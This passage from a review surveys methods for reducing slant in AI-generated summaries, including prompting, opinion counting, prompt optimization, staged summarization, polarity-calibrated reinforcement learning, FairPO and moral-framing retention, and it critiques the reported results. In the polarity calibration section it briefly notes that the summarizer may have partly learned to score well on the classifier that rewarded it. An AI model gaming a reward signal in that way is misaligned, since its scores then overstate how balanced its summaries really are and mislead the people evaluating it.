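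Huang and colleagues tested four prompts on FairNews, using a medium-sized model from each family. One described how to summarize fairly, one told the model to act as a fair summarizer, one gave step-by-step guidelines, and one supplied each publisher's political leaning. The step-by-step prompt improved fairness most consistently. The effects of the others depended on the model and the measure, and supplying the publishers' leanings lowered the quality of the summaries.

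Sentiment toward the main people and organizations hardly changed under any prompt. In all three families, the summaries also named fewer of the people, places and organizations in the sources. The measures don't capture political direction, so they can't show whether a lean became smaller. A summary with more neutral sentences and fewer names may be blander without being less slanted.

Choosing among finished summaries gave similarly mixed results. The largest model in each family compared its family's summaries in pairs and picked the fairest. This improved equal space for Llama 3 and changed little for Qwen 2.5. For Gemma 3, it improved ratio fairness but worsened most other measures.

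### Counting opinions first

In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) tested a more specific instruction, telling the model to count the opinions on each side and then write a summary that reflects those counts. They did this because people often reason better about "6 out of 8 reviews" than about a probability of 75%. In some versions, they also told the model to be fair, to act as an unbiased person or to think step by step.

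The experiment used sets of eight Amazon reviews or 30 political tweets, split evenly or 75% to 25% in either direction. One measure was the gap between each side's share of the source and its share of the summary, regardless of which side the summary favored. When models were already thinking step by step, adding the counting instruction reduced this gap in six of ten combinations of model and dataset. On reviews, the gap fell from 30.2 to 25.9 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini but rose from 25.5 to 30.0 for Llama 3 8B.

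In one example, Llama 3 8B skipped the count it was told to do, while the 70B version counted before summarizing. But larger models did not always benefit. The 70B model's gap fell from 38.4 to 33.0 points on tweets but rose slightly on reviews.

Giving the models the true counts produced the fairest summaries, which suggests that miscounting is part of the problem, but most users have no true counts to supply. Huang and colleagues argue that their measures help distinguish consistent bias from random unfairness, but the published averages ignore direction. A smaller gap could therefore come from a smaller slant, less random error or both.

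### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

Automated prompt optimization uses one model to improve the instructions given to another. Park and Kim used it to reduce the effect of outlet names on ratings of articles:

1. The model rates ten centrist articles with and without outlet names.
2. GPT-4.1 receives the earlier prompts and their scores for size (AS), direction (AC) and the two combined (SIPS), and writes a new prompt.
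3. The process repeats until the combined score falls below 0.3 or ten rounds have passed.

The prompt for Qwen grew from 550 to 2,969 characters over seven rounds. The longer version stressed impartiality and told the model to examine several signs of slant before giving a rating. The same prompt had very different effects on two models.

| Model | Size (AS) | Direction (AC) | Combined (SIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
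| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.439 → 0.385 | 0.605 → 0.088 | 0.529 → 0.279 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.479 → 0.178 | 0.540 → 0.480 | 0.510 → 0.362 |

Gemma's combined score improved less, but its result is better. The average shift that outlet names caused in its ratings fell from almost a full step to about a third of a step.

Park and Kim conclude that Qwen became insensitive to outlet names, but its direction score of 0.088 is too low to support this. A model that ignored the names would score 0.33. Qwen's score means that it failed the test for centrist outlets on at least 74% of articles, so centrist names still changed most of its ratings. Park and Kim did not test the new prompt on summaries.

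### Summarizing speeches, then themes

Changing the procedure worked better than asking for equal attention. Cunningham and colleagues divided the summary of a debate into three steps:

1. The model summarizes each speech separately, listing its issues, positions, arguments and proposals, with a headline and a few quotations.
2. It combines all the positions into one summary, and does the same for the issues, arguments and proposals.
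3. It combines these four summaries into a summary of the debate.

The first step takes each speech as a separate input, so no speech can be overlooked for being in the middle of a long input. The table shows scores calculated from the paper's regression coefficients for the first, middle and last speakers.

| Model | Single step: first, middle, last | Speeches then themes: first, middle, last |
|---|---|---|
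| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

The differences between speakers shrank for every model, but the summaries did not always improve overall. Claude Haiku 4.5's average across the whole debate hardly changed (0.21 to 0.22), so the differences shrank mostly because early speakers' scores fell. Claude Sonnet 4's average rose from 0.23 to 0.28.

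The thematic step was essential for the smaller models. When Phi-4 summarized each speech and then combined the summaries without this step, the last speaker's score rose from 0.19 to 0.55 while the middle speaker's stayed at 0.08.

The procedure removed much of a consistent bias toward certain speaking positions, but the Claude models still represented left-of-center parties better. Phi-4's preference for those parties became measurable only once its summaries included enough speakers. Uneven attention therefore can't fully explain the party gap. The Claude models also continued to represent speakers of languages other than English less faithfully. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to training data and the amount of text available in each language, but they did not vary either one.

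### Rewarding a summary for matching its sources

Polarity calibration trains a summarizer to keep the balance of its sources. *Polarity* here means a score from 0 to 1, from negative to positive for reviews and from liberal to conservative for news. *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization* first trained a model, Flan-T5-large, to imitate human summaries. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes summaries and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. The score, or reward, was

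*reward = α × polarity + β × content + γ × fluency*

The content term measures similarity in meaning to the source, the fluency term measures grammatical correctness, and α, β and γ are weights. The polarity term is

*−|summary's polarity − source's polarity|*

Suppose a product's reviews have an average sentiment score of 0.75. A summary that contains only praise and scores 0.95 receives a reward of −0.20, while one that mentions a complaint and scores 0.80 receives −0.05. A neutral summary that scores 0.50 receives −0.25, so the reward discourages bland text as well as excessive praise.

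| Training on product reviews | Average polarity error | Word overlap with human summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.178 | 29.2 |
| With the polarity reward | 0.125 | 25.2 |
| With polarity and content rewards | 0.155 | 28.1 |
| With all three rewards | 0.153 | 28.4 |

With the polarity reward alone, the model matched the reviews' balance better than human summaries did (0.141), but its summaries lost content. Adding the other rewards restored most of the content but reversed about half of the improvement in polarity. On political news, the full method reduced the error from 0.161 to 0.139 with almost no loss of overlap.

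In one example, the original summary of a hiking boot contains only praise, while the calibrated summary mentions reports of blisters. Calibration appears to have removed a positive lean here, but the published errors don't show direction, so they could also have fallen because random error decreased. The same classifier supplied the polarity reward and measured the result, so the model may partly have learned to score well on that classifier. However, four human evaluators' average bias rating also fell, from 0.45 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

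### Training against a consistent lean

FairPO, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates unevenness within each summary from a lean across all of them. It starts with a model's summary of a set of reviews or tweets and finds the groups whose views the summary covers most and least. It then has the model write two more summaries, one after removing a few texts from the most covered group and one after removing a few from the least covered group. The most even of the three summaries becomes the preferred example, and the least even becomes the rejected one.

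Training makes the preferred summary more likely and the rejected one less likely. FairPO also tracks which groups the model has over-represented in recent examples. For example, if recent summaries have favored negative reviews, training gives more weight to a preferred summary that increases coverage of positive ones.

| Model | Average unevenness within a summary | Consistent lean across summaries |
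|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.14 → 4.53 | 1.30 → 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.12 → 4.04 | 1.57 → 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.11 → 4.15 | 1.35 → 0.46 |

With FairPO, the consistent lean fell by 62–73%, while unevenness within summaries fell by only 12–21%. This is good evidence that FairPO removed much of the lean, although individual summaries remained uneven. In a separate test with Llama, training without the extra weights produced almost the same unevenness (4.42, compared with 4.39 with the weights) but a larger lean (0.64, compared with 0.39).

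Most of the improvement came from product reviews. On political tweets, the lean was only about 0.60 before training and fell to between 0.40 and 0.48 afterward. A fairness prompt reduced it to between 0.32 and 0.45 but also lowered the quality of the summaries, severely for Gemma. A judge model found no loss of quality with FairPO.

People compared 30 pairs of review summaries, with one summary in each pair from FairPO and the other from ordinary preference training. They judged the FairPO summary fairer in 18 pairs and the other summary fairer in nine. Li and colleagues report this difference as significant, but a simple sign test gives a *p*-value of 0.12.

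### How further training can create a lean

Training a model to summarize better can also make its summaries less balanced. *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* trained nine older models on summaries of tweets about Covid-19 and politics. It compared updating all of a model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) with three methods that update only a small share. One of these, adapter tuning, adds small new layers and trains only those.

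The table shows the lean for five of the models on evenly split tweets, where negative scores mean that the summary favors the left.

| Model | Before training | All parameters updated | Adapter tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART Base | −0.03 | −0.26 | −0.05 |
| BART Large | −0.02 | −0.29 | −0.05 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| T5 Small | −0.04 | −0.19 | −0.35 |
| T5 Base | −0.14 | −0.13 | +0.03 |

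Updating all the parameters increased the measured leftward lean in eight of the nine models. Adapter tuning, which updates fewer parameters, avoided most of the increase in the BART models and matched human summaries about as well as full updating did. But it made T5 Small lean further left, so updating fewer parameters does not reliably reduce the slant.

These signed scores come from the same models before and after training, so they are more direct evidence of a cause than a questionnaire is. Part of the change could still be scoring error, because the classifier may have reacted to the style of the template that the training summaries followed for majority and minority opinions.

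The training text mattered too. With adapter tuning, BART Base scored −0.05 after training on both topics but −0.21 after training only on Covid-19 tweets. The paper concludes that training on varied topics is important when tuning changes only a few parameters. But the single-topic sets were also smaller, which could explain some of the difference.

### Removing or keeping charged language

Some methods target emotional language. *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (2025) presents NeutraSum, a summarizer trained with two penalties intended to make it more neutral. On one automated measure of emotional wording, its summaries scored 2.88, compared with 3.53 for a standard BART summarizer and 2.34 for summaries by human experts. The paper also tests the model with a political questionnaire. Neither test measures whether the summaries moved left or right of their sources, so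 the lower score could reflect blander wording with no change in political lean.

*News is More than a Collection of Facts* takes the opposite approach and tries to keep a journalist's moral language, such as words that present an action as cruel or unjust. It compared five ways of asking for a summary of up to 200 words:

- a plain request
- a request to preserve the article's moral framing
- a request to list the morally charged words first and then keep them
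- a request to keep words chosen by human annotators
- a request to keep words chosen by a trained classifier

People rated Llama-3-70B's summaries of 60 news articles. The plain summaries kept an average of 5.9 morally charged words, compared with 8.8 when the classifier chose which words to keep and 10.0 when people did. Crowd workers rated how well each summary preserved the moral framing from 1 to 5, and their average rating rose from 3.15 for plain summaries to 3.40 with the classifier. Eight media experts rated summaries of 24 of the articles, and their average rose more, from 2.83 to 3.96. Neither group rated the summaries with human-chosen words higher than those with the classifier's, so keeping more charged words does not always preserve more of the framing.

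Methods meant to reduce slant can add judgments that are not in the article. When experts explained their ratings, 23% of their comments on summaries from the list-first method concerned moral language added to neutral passages, compared with 14% for the simple request to preserve framing and 2.4% for the classifier method.

Preserving moral framing counteracts blandness, but measuring how well a method preserves it doesn't test for political lean. The published ratings combine articles from all political sides, so a method could raise the average rating and still introduce a lean by keeping more of one side's moral language than the other's.
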